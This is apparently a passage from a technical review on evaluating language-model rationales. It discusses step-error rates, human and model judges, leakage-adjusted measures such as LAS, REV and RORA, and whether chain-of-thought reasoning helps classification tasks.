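
The reasoning in the magnet rationale is valid, but its premise is false, and a reader without the picture would not notice the error. The rationale differs from the reference by only a few words, and the models' rationales scored about 91 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference ones. Word overlap is therefore a poor substitute for checking premises. When Zhang and colleagues added image features to the input, 17 of the 28 errors that involved invented content disappeared.

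### Step errors in reasoning models

Recent models write much longer chains, often about much harder problems. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level math problems from three leading models of 2025. Experts marked 1,860 steps and failed 42% of them under the strict rule. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

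Yeadon and colleagues tested newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 79 hard physics questions. Of the models' 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the model repaired or abandoned the error, made it in a side remark, or would have reached the same answer without it. Only the other two, about 1% of the right answers, depended on a bad argument. In one of them, the model had to count the values below 14. It wrongly argued that two values were exactly equal, when they were about 11.79 and 11.85, but both were below 14, so the count was still right.

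Zhu and colleagues' study lacks this kind of count. The count suggests that these models rarely reach the right answer to a hard physics question by a bad argument, though they could easily do so more often in classification.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped which earlier steps each step builds on, and had a model judge whether the steps were correct. In three reasoning models, about 80% of wrong steps did not feed into the final answer, 14% led to a wrong answer, and 6% led to a right one. Counting all the errors in a long chain would therefore mostly measure how much the model explored, so it is best to start from the answer and trace back the steps it rests on.

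By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that early errors usually carried through to the end. Its 601 chains came from a model with very little prior training in writing out reasoning. All of them ended in wrong answers, so the sample excludes chains that reached the right answer despite an error.

Sometimes a rationale omits the step that produces the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong answers to counting tasks. In 434 (62%), a reader could not derive the model's answer from its written reasoning. Some rationales contained no arithmetic, and others confirmed a number stated before the counting started. Of 80 correct answers on lists longer than the models could usually handle, 30 also came without a real count. In one, the count stopped at 93 and the text then read "settle on 198", which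 was the correct answer.

### People, model judges and proof checkers

Expert readers are slow and disagree about details. Expert reading for *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, about two and a half hours per solution. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. Yeadon and colleagues also asked for the type of error, but dropped the question because about three quarters of the judgements fell into two categories. The four faults above are useful for finding problems, but a second reader needs to check the counts of each fault.

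Annotators seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In Lee and colleagues' study, annotators given text already divided into steps agreed closely on each step's role, such as planning or inference (0.89, where 1 is perfect). In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators judged whether whole chains used formal or everyday reasoning, and agreement (kappa) was only 0.29 for a reasoning model and 0.15 for an ordinary one. Judging whether a text "looks like real reasoning" is probably closer to the second task.

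Fluent writing may also sway readers. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) tested which of 12 qualities best predicted the responses people preferred on math and logic questions. Correctness, completeness and plausibility (defined as sounding right regardless of truth) were among the best predictors. Ye and Durrett warned that convincing explanations may deceive users into believing wrong answers. Neither study measured how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason to check a rationale's premises before judging whether it makes sense.

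Model judges are much cheaper, but weak ones tend to be too lenient. Pandit and colleagues scored 29 of them with a measure called balanced F1:

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of correct steps the judge accepts and b is the share of wrong steps it catches. GPT-4.1 scored 25 out of 100. Together with its other published score, this implies that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 14% of wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 86. The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which critiques its own steps as it goes, at first flagged 11% of them when about 20% were wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the opposite bias in Yeadon and colleagues' tests, where it caught 97% of faulty solutions but also flagged 92% of flawless ones.

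Wang and colleagues tested several 2026 models on the *Hard2Verify* solutions. GPT-5.4 scored 84 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step as wrong, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps. Combining the verdicts of three copies of a weaker open model beat Opus at 8 to 16% of the cost, though by these figures GPT-5.4 alone did slightly better than the three copies.

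A more serious bias appears when the judge knows the official answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight model judges the physics solutions with and without that answer. Knowing it raised their average balanced accuracy, the mean of a and b for whole solutions, from 64% to 80%. But a rule that compares only the final answers would have scored 89%. The judges caught many more errors in solutions with wrong answers, but they showed no sign of improvement on solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step.

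The researchers then gave the judges wrong answers labelled as official. When the official answer matched a faulty solution's own wrong answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 19% of the faulty solutions, down from 83%. When the researchers paired flawless solutions with a wrong official answer, the judges flagged far more of them, and in 83% of the newly flagged solutions they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. A judge can easily be given a wrong answer by accident, because 16 of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely had a faulty official answer. Anyone who uses a model to check soundness should withhold the answer and test the judge on flawless rationales as well as faulty ones.

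A formal proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Fluent wording doesn't affect the result, but checking a rationale this way requires translating it into a formal language, and the translation can supply a step the rationale left out or change a claim. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes VeryTrace, a tool that translates reasoning into a language a computer can check and uses the errors it finds to repair the reasoning. This suits mathematics, but the difficult part of the stadium item is deciding whether a vote on public money makes a story political, and a proof checker would take that as a premise.

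### What reading cannot settle

A wrong step may be a real attempt at reasoning that failed. In the problem about Jill, the model worked out the hours for each job and multiplied them by the right rates, but used 30 where it needed 50.

A sound rationale also doesn't show that the model used it. On e-SNLI, InstructGPT found supporting words for almost any label, right or wrong, so a good explanation there is little evidence of how the model chose its label.

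The written steps can also be less accurate than whatever produced the answer. In another problem from Wei and colleagues, a store hires 60 workers and a third of them quit. The model wrote "60 - 1/3 = 40", which is false, and then correctly used 40. It may have calculated 60 − 20 without writing it down. If so, a reader who grades only the text would record an error that wasn't in the model's calculation.

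The links between steps in a rationale may not reflect how the steps influence each other inside the model. Lee and colleagues compared their map of which steps build on which with a measure of influence inside one model, based on how much the later text changed when a step was hidden. The measure predicted the mapped links no better than guessing that each step builds on the ones just before it.

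## Measuring whether a rationale adds anything to the question and answer

A rationale that only repeats the question and answer may have no false premises or bad steps, so checking it for soundness can miss the problem. A reader can catch it by crossing out whatever repeats the question or states the answer. Doing this to the rationale about Willie Davis leaves nothing. This method is slow for thousands of rationales. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers developed several automatic measures for short rationales. Each compares how well a second model, the evaluator, predicts the answer with and without the rationale.

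### Why the simple test fails

The simplest measure is the difference in an evaluator's accuracy with and without the rationales. If it gets 60% of questions right without them and 75% right with them, the rationales score 0.15.

Label leakage makes this measure unreliable. A rationale leaks the label if it states or paraphrases the answer. An evaluator given the rationale "The answer is Billing" will predict Billing almost every time, even though the rationale gives no reason for that answer.

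Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* that the effect can be very large. They studied CoS-E, a dataset of rationales people wrote for multiple-choice questions on common sense. One of the researchers sorted 1,221 of these rationales by whether they leaked the answer and whether they added background knowledge. The team also trained T5, a small Google model, to answer the questions, with rationales included in 5% of the training examples. Without a rationale, the trained model got 54% of the test questions right.

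| Adds background? | Leaks the answer? | Share of CoS-E | Example | Accuracy with the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 5% | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 7% | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country." | 87% |
| No | No | 44% | "This word is most relevant" | 55% |
| No | Yes | 45% | "discount shop retail shop" | 89% |

The rationales that leaked the answer and added nothing scored best. By this measure, rationales like "discount shop retail shop" are better than ones like the rationale about air, which explains why a basketball with a hole in it can't be full of air. The four groups contain different questions, and the first has only 59, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points.

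### Separating the rationales that leak

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction, known as LAS. It measures how much a rationale helps an observer predict the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. The evaluator first tries to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and if it succeeds, the rationale counts as leaking. LAS is the plain average of the accuracy differences in the two groups:

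LAS = ½ × (difference for leaking rationales + difference for the rest)

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak. In that group, they raise the evaluator's accuracy from 60% to 95%, a difference of 0.35. In the other 20, they raise it from 60% to 65%, a difference of 0.05. The simple measure gives 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.29, while LAS gives 0.20.

LAS only partly corrects for leakage, because the leaking group still counts for half of the score, however little its rationales add. If every rationale leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

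Accuracy is also too coarse for judging single rationales. The score for one rationale can only be −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 whenever the evaluator would have got the answer right anyway. LAS was 0 for 56% of 250 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for correct answers.

### REV and the vacuous baseline

That count comes from *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022). *REV* replaced accuracy with probability and changed the comparison to a vacuous baseline, a sentence made by joining the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

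They trained two evaluators on human rationales and correct answers. One, g′, predicts the answer *y* from the baseline *b* alone. The other, g, predicts it from the baseline and the rationale *r* together. The score is

REV = log g[r,b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. A dataset's score is the average over its rationales.

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60. The rationale "Food spoils more slowly in the cold, and a refrigerator keeps food cold" might raise this to 0.90, for a score of log 0.90 − log 0.60, or about 0.41 nats. "Mushrooms stay fresh if you keep them in the refrigerator" might raise it only to 0.61, for a score of about 0.02. A rationale that pointed to a different answer and cut the probability to 0.30 would score about −0.69.

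The model g′ can be uncertain about the answer even though the baseline sentence contains it. Its input leaves out the question and the options, so it has to identify which words in the sentence were the answer. This is REV's main weakness.

In Chen and colleagues' own tests, REV agreed with human judgments better than the accuracy measures did. The tests used ECQA, which has the same kind of common-sense questions as CoS-E but more careful human rationales. For 230 questions, people judged how much rationales from four sources added. REV ranked the sources in the same order as people did, while LAS and the simple accuracy difference did not. REV also gave low scores to many off-topic rationales. For "How is a dog likely to communicate with another dog?", a human rationale about barking scored 2.11, while "Bark is covering", a sentence from a knowledge base, scored −4.37.

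REV doesn't measure whether an answer is right. GPT-3's chains of thought had an average REV score of 0.92, and those from LaMDA, a Google model, averaged 0.99, although GPT-3 got 77% of the questions right and LaMDA only 59%. Scores were also similar for right and wrong answers. This fits Ye and Durrett's finding that a model can write a supporting explanation for almost any label.

Even on ECQA, REV sometimes gives a trivial rationale a high score. One question is what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, and the answer is "get tired". The model's rationale only combined the question and answer, ending with "it's likely to happen if you are getting tired". It scored 1.36, meaning that it made the answer almost four times as likely, while human rationales in ECQA averaged 0.79. The rationale may have helped simply because it repeated the answer, which made it easier for the evaluator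 to pick the right words from the baseline.

### RORA and the words that leak

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tried to make the evaluator ignore leaked answers. Its main test used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each require several facts. For example, one question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale is that Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people and people can ride horses.

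RORA works in three stages:

1. **Find the leaking words.** A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. Jiang and colleagues chose a simple one because it can hardly learn to reason and so has to rely on giveaway words. They then calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset and mark the words above a threshold.
2. **Rewrite them for every answer.** Another model fills in the marked words as if the answer were True, and again as if it were False. "The answer is True" would have a counterpart reading "The answer is False", but both copies keep the correct label. Marked words that don't depend on the answer mostly come back unchanged.
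3. **Train an evaluator on all the copies.** Its training includes a penalty for relying on cues that work in some copies and not in others.

The training minimizes

L = Σₑ [ Lᵉ(Φ) + λ × ‖∇w Lᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ is the evaluator, Lᵉ is its error on the copies rewritten for answer e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large if scaling the evaluator's outputs up or down would reduce its error on one set of copies. To keep the gradient small on every set, the evaluator has to use information that works equally well in all of them.

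A rationale's RORA score is the log-probability this evaluator assigns to the correct answer after reading the question and the original rationale, minus the log-probability a second model assigns to it after reading only the question. The comparison doesn't use a vacuous sentence.

Jiang and colleagues compared the measures on four kinds of rationale. A good measure should give similar scores to the rationales in the first two columns and lower scores to those in the last two.

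| Measure | Human rationale | Human rationale plus "The answer is True" | Vacuous: "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" | Only "The answer is True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA has the right order. Under the simple accuracy difference, a vacuous sentence scores nearly three times as much as a human rationale.

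REV fails here because the vacuous baseline already reveals the answer. On a true-or-false question, g′ can predict the answer just from whether the sentence reads "could" or "could not". If g′ gives the answer a probability near 1, log g′[b](y) is close to 0 and no rationale can score much above 0. "The answer is True" presumably leads g to assign a probability near 1 too, so its score of 0.147 is probably close to the highest possible. Human rationales score below 0, which means that adding facts to the baseline slightly lowered the probability the evaluator gave the answer.

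The same problem may affect other classification tasks. Human rationales in e-SNLI scored only 0.075 under REV. Chen and colleagues blamed the many rationales that follow templates such as "A implies B". But their baseline for e-SNLI also states that the first sentence implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the second, so even an excellent explanation could hardly have scored well.

Jiang and colleagues found another weakness in REV, which gave a restatement of the question a score of 0.436, higher than the average for human rationales on either of their datasets. An evaluator that has both the question and the baseline can identify the answer from the words that appear only in the baseline. RORA avoids this problem because both of its models receive the question as input.

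RORA is better for comparing large sets of rationales than for judging one. It ranked four language models in the same order as human judges did, from GPT-4 at 0.283 to Flan-T5 at 0.061. For single rationales, its correlation with human scores was only 0.36 (REV's was 0.05). The scores also depend heavily on the evaluator. Switching to a different one raised the score for human rationales from 0.115 to 0.381, though vacuous and answer-only rationales still scored far lower. Someone with a few dozen rationales would probably do better to read them than to score them with RORA.

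### How training data can teach triviality

A model that learns from trivial rationales may write them too. The human rationales in CoS-E and ECQA differ greatly in how much they add, even though the questions come from the same source. For a question about what you wait alongside in a reception area, the CoS-E rationale is "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area". The ECQA rationale also explains why the motel, the chair and the other options are wrong.

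Sun and colleagues report in their introduction that people found additional information in 93% of ECQA rationales and 12% of CoS-E rationales. Their abstract gives 88% and 7%, and when people compared the two datasets directly on 120 questions, the figures were 86% and 30%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap is wide in every count. ECQA also scores higher on RORA, at 1.30 compared with 0.40 for CoS-E, which is not much above the 0.33 for vacuous sentences.

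ECQA rationales also leak the answer more often than CoS-E rationales. People who saw only the rationale and the answer options picked the right answer 78% of the time for ECQA and 43% for CoS-E. A good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious, so throwing out every rationale that leaks the answer would remove many of the best ones.

Some evidence suggests that models pick up these habits. Chen and colleagues trained T5 on each dataset to write rationales for correct answers, and the rationales' average REV score was 0.78 for ECQA and 0.41 for CoS-E. These scores are not strictly comparable because each dataset had its own evaluators. Sun and colleagues had people judge rationales from models trained on each dataset and found a small difference. About 42% of the ECQA model's rationales added background, compared with 38% of the CoS-E model's.

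Filtering training data for correct answers, as Zhu and colleagues did, does not help remove trivial rationales, because a rationale that restates the question can easily end in the right answer. GPT-4o's check of their rationales may also have missed trivial ones, so some of the 23 trivial rationales in their sample of failures may reflect a pattern the model learned from its training data.

### Measures for long reasoning traces

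LAS, REV and RORA suit rationales of a sentence or two. A reasoning model's trace can run to hundreds of steps and nearly always states the answer, often well before the end. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly measures how much each part of a trace contributes, or whether a rationale helps predict the model's behavior on a different question.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long opening portions of a reasoning trace and recorded whether they could finish the problem. The trace's transfer utility is the average accuracy over all lengths. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open reasoning models on math, science and logic questions, and tested traces that had reached the right answer.

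A trace that opened with "the answer is 5" would do very well on this measure, so another version of the measure uses only openings in which the right answer has not yet appeared. It ranks the models in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.84. A separate score measures how evenly the weaker models' first successes are spread along the trace. It is 0% if they always come at the same point and 100% if every point is equally likely.

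GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models but came 11th on transfer utility. Its traces may still have been useful to GPT-OSS itself, because a strong model can skip steps that a weaker model would need.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores each step of a rationale by how much it lowers the perplexity of the correct answer. For a one-word answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability. A step that raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers perplexity from 4 to 2, a gain of 2, while a step that raises it from 0.50 to 1 gains only 1. Both steps add 0.69 nats of log probability, so the perplexity score gives more weight to early progress. A step that only states the right answer would also score well.

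*InfoDensity* (2026) measures how uncertain the model is about each word as it writes a step, and treats a fall in uncertainty as progress. This method doesn't need the correct answer, but it could give misleadingly high scores to steps that repeat the question, because copied words are easy to predict.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had a model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. The step's advantage is the difference in how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a step that began "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" raised this rate from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", did not change it. In the model they studied most closely, Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, fewer than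 2% of math steps clearly changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points.

The length of a rationale alone seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared wordy and concise versions of the same reasoning across 25 models, and the difference in accuracy was about zero for most independently trained reasoning models. The study also redacted numbers from the traces so that a model could not copy the answer.

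Newer versions of Hase and colleagues' idea avoid leakage by changing the question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor is given the original question and the model's answer, and predicts the model's answer to another question about the same text. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. An explanation that only repeats the original answer doesn't improve the prediction, because the predictor already has that answer.

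Results from this kind of test conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped predict the behavior of every model it tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five predictors and found that explanations from two Qwen models helped none of them before the models had extra training. It suggests that differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident predictions that were often wrong.

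### When restating the question is useful

A sentence that would make a short rationale trivial can be a reasonable first step in a longer one. It can pick out the relevant part of a long message, establish what the question requires, or expose a misreading. Exposing misreadings matters because they caused most of the errors that Shi and colleagues examined.

Step scores can undervalue such a sentence. Suppose the shop's model is sorting "My headphones will not stay charged", and the probability of Product fault starts at 0.30.

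| Step | Probability afterwards | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| "The customer says the headphones will not stay charged." | 0.30 | 0 |
| "Here 'charged' refers to the battery, not to a payment." | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| "A battery that loses its charge is faulty." | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The gains add up to 1.10 nats, the same as the gain from going directly from 0.30 to 0.90. The restatement is assigned none of the gain, but the table doesn't show what would have happened without it. The model might have gone straight to a sentence about payments.

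Du and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model works out a logical expression piece by piece and is strong enough to reach the right answer from any point in its trace. Every step then has an advantage of zero, including steps that the solution logically needs. Du and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, since such a step adds nothing to what the model was already going to do, but it makes a score of zero a poor reason to call a step unnecessary.

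Some definitions of which steps lead to the answer exclude restatements of the question. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) map each step to the smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question, is enough to derive it. A step that only restates the question can never belong to that set, because the question is already available. It would count as off the path to the answer even if the model relied on it heavily.

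It therefore makes sense to judge triviality on the whole rationale. A rationale is not trivial if something after the opening restatement supports the answer. Little direct evidence shows how often these restatements help a model, so leaving them out of the count seems safer than treating them as either reasoning or padding.

### Information the model did not use

LAS, REV, RORA and transfer utility all measure what a second model can get from a rationale, but the model that wrote the rationale may have reached its answer in some other way.

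Chen and colleagues gave T5 the correct answers to ECQA questions and had it write only the rationales. These scored 0.78 under REV, almost as high as the human-written ones. When T5 had to choose the answers itself, its rationales scored 0.58 if it answered first and 0.56 if it wrote the rationale first. T5's highest-scoring rationales were thus for answers it had been given and had not worked out. A high REV score is good evidence that a rationale isn't trivial, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the rationale.

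Readers also often can't tell which steps mattered to the model. Du and colleagues had language models identify, from the text alone, the steps that changed the outcome. Even models trained for this task reached at most about a fifth of the achievable score on traces with right answers, and about half on traces with wrong ones.

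## Comparing answers with and without rationales in classification

A rationale can be informative even if the model could have answered without writing it. To test whether a model needs rationales for a task, researchers can compare its scores on the same questions with and without them. In classification, the scores are often close.

### Why a label may need no written steps

A label is a token or two long, so a model that answers directly has to work it out in about one pass through its network. One pass is often enough, because the clues are in the text and the prompt lists the possible answers. For example, "striker" and "penalty" suggest the label Sport, and the answer to a question that starts with "Who" is usually a person. Long multiplication is different because each step needs the result of an earlier one, which the model can store by writing it down.

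Including possible answers in the prompt seems in itself to affect whether a model writes out its reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them as yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer and as questions with no options. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B still wrote out some reasoning in 37% of its replies to the yes-or-no version, 87% to the multiple-choice version and 90% to the version with no options.

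Some new models can't write reasons at all. A decision model takes a question and a list of labels, and returns a probability for each label from a single pass. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, compared one called Jev with 19 language models. They used a score called macro-F1. For one label, F1 combines precision P (the share of items with that label that deserve it) and recall R (the share of items deserving the label that get it):

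F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels equally, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Jev scored below the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points, at about 1/44 of the cost. On the other task, recognizing features of Indian English, it beat all 19 language models. Because the models differ, the gap doesn't measure the value of written reasoning, but a model can clearly classify fairly well in a single pass.

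### What a fair comparison requires

The two conditions should use the same model and differ only in whether it writes a rationale. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical events, therefore leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash out of its paired comparison.

The answer-only condition must also be free of reasoning, which a setting called "off" or "minimal" does not guarantee. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting. Lei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking off, still wrote out inferences in 69% to 84% of its answers to four-option questions, depending on the subject.

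A strict instruction to answer without reasoning works better. Across six models, it cut the share of replies with visible reasoning from 46% to 5% on multiple-choice questions and from 5% to 0.1% on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed at about 85% on yes-or-no questions but fell by about 15 points on open-ended math.

Forcing a model to answer immediately is riskier than instructing it to. When Lei and colleagues began the model's reply with "The answer is", accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 84% to 75% in the four models they tested this way. The strict instruction had caused no such loss, so the odd format probably caused the drop. Anyone using these answers as a baseline would mistake the drop for a benefit of reasoning.

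Models answer with some randomness, so the comparison needs repeated runs and should keep the result for each item as well as the total. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which looks only at questions that the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other. Of 77 questions from the American law school admission test, Claude Opus 4 got six right only with thinking on and none right only with thinking off. If thinking made no difference, each of the six would be equally likely to favor either condition, and the chance of all six favoring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. For GPT-5 the split was four to none, which has a probability of 12.5%, so its gain of 5 points could easily be luck.

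Finally, the comparison should record the tokens or time each method uses. A chain of thought takes more computation than a direct answer, and the same amount of computation might give a better result if used differently, such as for a vote among several direct answers.

### The 2024 survey

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a large study from before reasoning models were common, found that a chain of thought helps mainly on symbolic tasks, math and logic. The researchers searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without, which the researchers did not count as a win given the extra computing.

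They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on grade-school math, but were small or absent on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. The equals sign therefore partly reflects whether the model calculated, not just what the question contained. Among questions without math, they found no feature that predicted when a chain of thought would help.

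In tests that separated planning a solution from carrying it out, most of the benefit of rationales came from carrying it out. This helps explain why rationales improve classification so little, since choosing a topic or sentiment label seldom requires calculation.

### Five classification tasks in 2026

In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared answers with and without rationales on classification tasks. Their five datasets cover news topics (AG News), question types (TREC), the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), irony (SemEval-2018) and sarcasm (iSarcasmEval). They tested four small models and five large ones, including GPT-5.2, and ran every combination five times with no examples in the prompt.

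Besides the direct answer, they tried six ways of reasoning. One adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt to produce a chain of reasoning, and another takes a vote among several such chains. Two search through lines of thought arranged as a tree or a graph. One gathers separate cues and combines the labels they suggest. The last allows a chain of up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512.

The table gives the average change in macro-F1 compared with the direct answer, in percentage points, calculated from their results. The range across models is in brackets.

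| Task | Large models, short chain | Large models, long chain | Small models, short chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | +0.8 (−1.2 to +2.9) | +1.4 (−0.4 to +4.9) | +3.5 (+0.7 to +5.6) |
| Question type | +1.0 (−0.3 to +3.3) | +0.1 (−1.6 to +2.4) | −6.1 (−11.4 to −1.3) |
| Sentiment | −0.2 (−1.0 to +0.1) | +0.3 (−0.8 to +0.9) | −0.5 (−2.3 to +0.5) |
| Irony | −0.4 (−4.6 to +5.0) | +2.4 (−3.5 to +8.5) | +8.2 (−8.2 to +22.1) |
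| Sarcasm | +1.3 (−2.1 to +6.9) | +5.1 (−0.8 to +12.5) | +7.5 (−9.9 to +21.0) |

Guo and colleagues describe the gains from a short chain or a vote as typically 1% to 3% on large models, though their figures suggest slightly smaller gains. A short chain raised the score by 0.5 points on average over the 25 combinations of large model and task, but lowered it in 10 of them. A vote raised the average by 1.0 points. The tree search often lowered scores sharply, including from 83 to 48 for GPT-4o-mini on news topics.

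The small models' large gains on sarcasm may not reflect reasoning. The four models scored between 29 and 62 when they answered directly, but all scored between 47 and 53 with a short chain, so the models that started low gained and the one that started high lost. Qwen3-8B, which gained 21 points, labelled only 32% of the tweets correctly without a chain and 59% with one. Because there are only two labels, reversing every direct answer would have given 68%. The chain probably corrected a tendency to overuse one label.

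Examples in the prompt can provide some of the same benefit as reasoning. Four examples raised Qwen3-8B's direct-answer score on news topics by 7.8 points, more than the 5.6 it gained from a reasoning chain. With four examples, reasoning changed GPT-5.2's scores by half a point or less on topics, question types and sentiment, but it added 2.5 points on irony and 2.2 on sarcasm, where the intended meaning often differs from the literal one.

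Some of the losses come from questions with debatable labels. The dataset labels "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as Human. A model chose Human when it answered directly but Description when it used a chain of thought, which is a reasonable reading of the question. As with the baseball question about Willie Davis, the reasoning may be fine even though the answer doesn't follow the dataset's convention.

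Guo and colleagues also measured what the extra text buys. Their marginal efficiency (ME) divides the change in macro-F1 by the change in tokens:

ME = (F1ₛ − F1₀) / (Tₛ − T₀) × 10⁸

Here s is the reasoning method, 0 is the direct answer, and T is the total number of tokens in prompts and replies over the whole test set. The printed formula multiplies by 10³, but the tables use 10⁸, so ME is the number of percentage points gained per million extra tokens.

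For GPT-5.2 on sarcasm, the long chain raised macro-F1 from 0.7495 to 0.7935. Total tokens, calculated from another of the paper's measures, rose from about 132,000 to 615,000. ME is therefore 0.0440 / 483,000 × 10⁸, or about 9.1 (the paper's table has 9.15). Across 1,400 tweets, the 4.4-point gain took about 345 extra tokens per tweet.

ME depends on the size of the test set, so it isn't reliable for comparing tasks. The long chain has a higher ME on question types (11.4) than on sarcasm, but the question dataset has only 500 questions. On that dataset, the chain used about 262 extra tokens per question to gain 1.5 points, or 176 tokens per question for each point. On sarcasm, it used only 78 extra tokens per tweet for each point, which makes it more than twice as efficient there despite the lower ME.

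### Does reasoning hurt simple sentiment tasks?

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, reported a much larger loss. They tested 504 configurations of models and prompts on film reviews with two labels, product reviews with five, and social media comments with 27 emotions. According to their abstract, reasoning lowered F1 by up to 19.9 points on the two-label task and raised it by up to 16.0 points on the emotion task.

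These two numbers come from different kinds of comparison. The loss of 19.9 is the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from. R1 had a lot of extra training, so the models differ in more than whether they reason. The gap also disappears when the prompt includes examples, with both models scoring 99.3. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to tell praise from complaint, so R1's low score without them probably reflects how it handled the instructions alone.

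The gain of 16.0, by contrast, comes from turning on thinking in a single model, Magistral. Huang and Wang made this kind of comparison for seven models, both without examples and with whatever number of examples worked best. The table shows the average changes in F1 points, calculated from their results.

| Task | Reasoning model vs its base model: no examples | Best number of examples | Thinking on vs off in one model: no examples | Best number of examples |
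|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | −5.9 | −1.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Product reviews, 5 labels | −7.6 | −5.2 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Emotions, 27 labels | −2.2 | +2.0 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

Within one model, thinking helped in 9 of the 14 comparisons on film reviews. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five, and Huang and Wang report no repeated runs, so this does not show a clear difference. On emotions, thinking helped in 12 of 14, which is unlikely to be luck. The study therefore supports the claim that reasoning helps when there are many similar categories, but not that it generally hurts on simple classification tasks.

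The prompt asked for a short explanation with every label, even with thinking off. The examples put the label before the explanation, so the explanation could not influence the label. Generating explanations would still have slowed the answer-only condition, making the relative slowdown from thinking look smaller. Even so, thinking took up to 54 times as long.

### Over-deliberation

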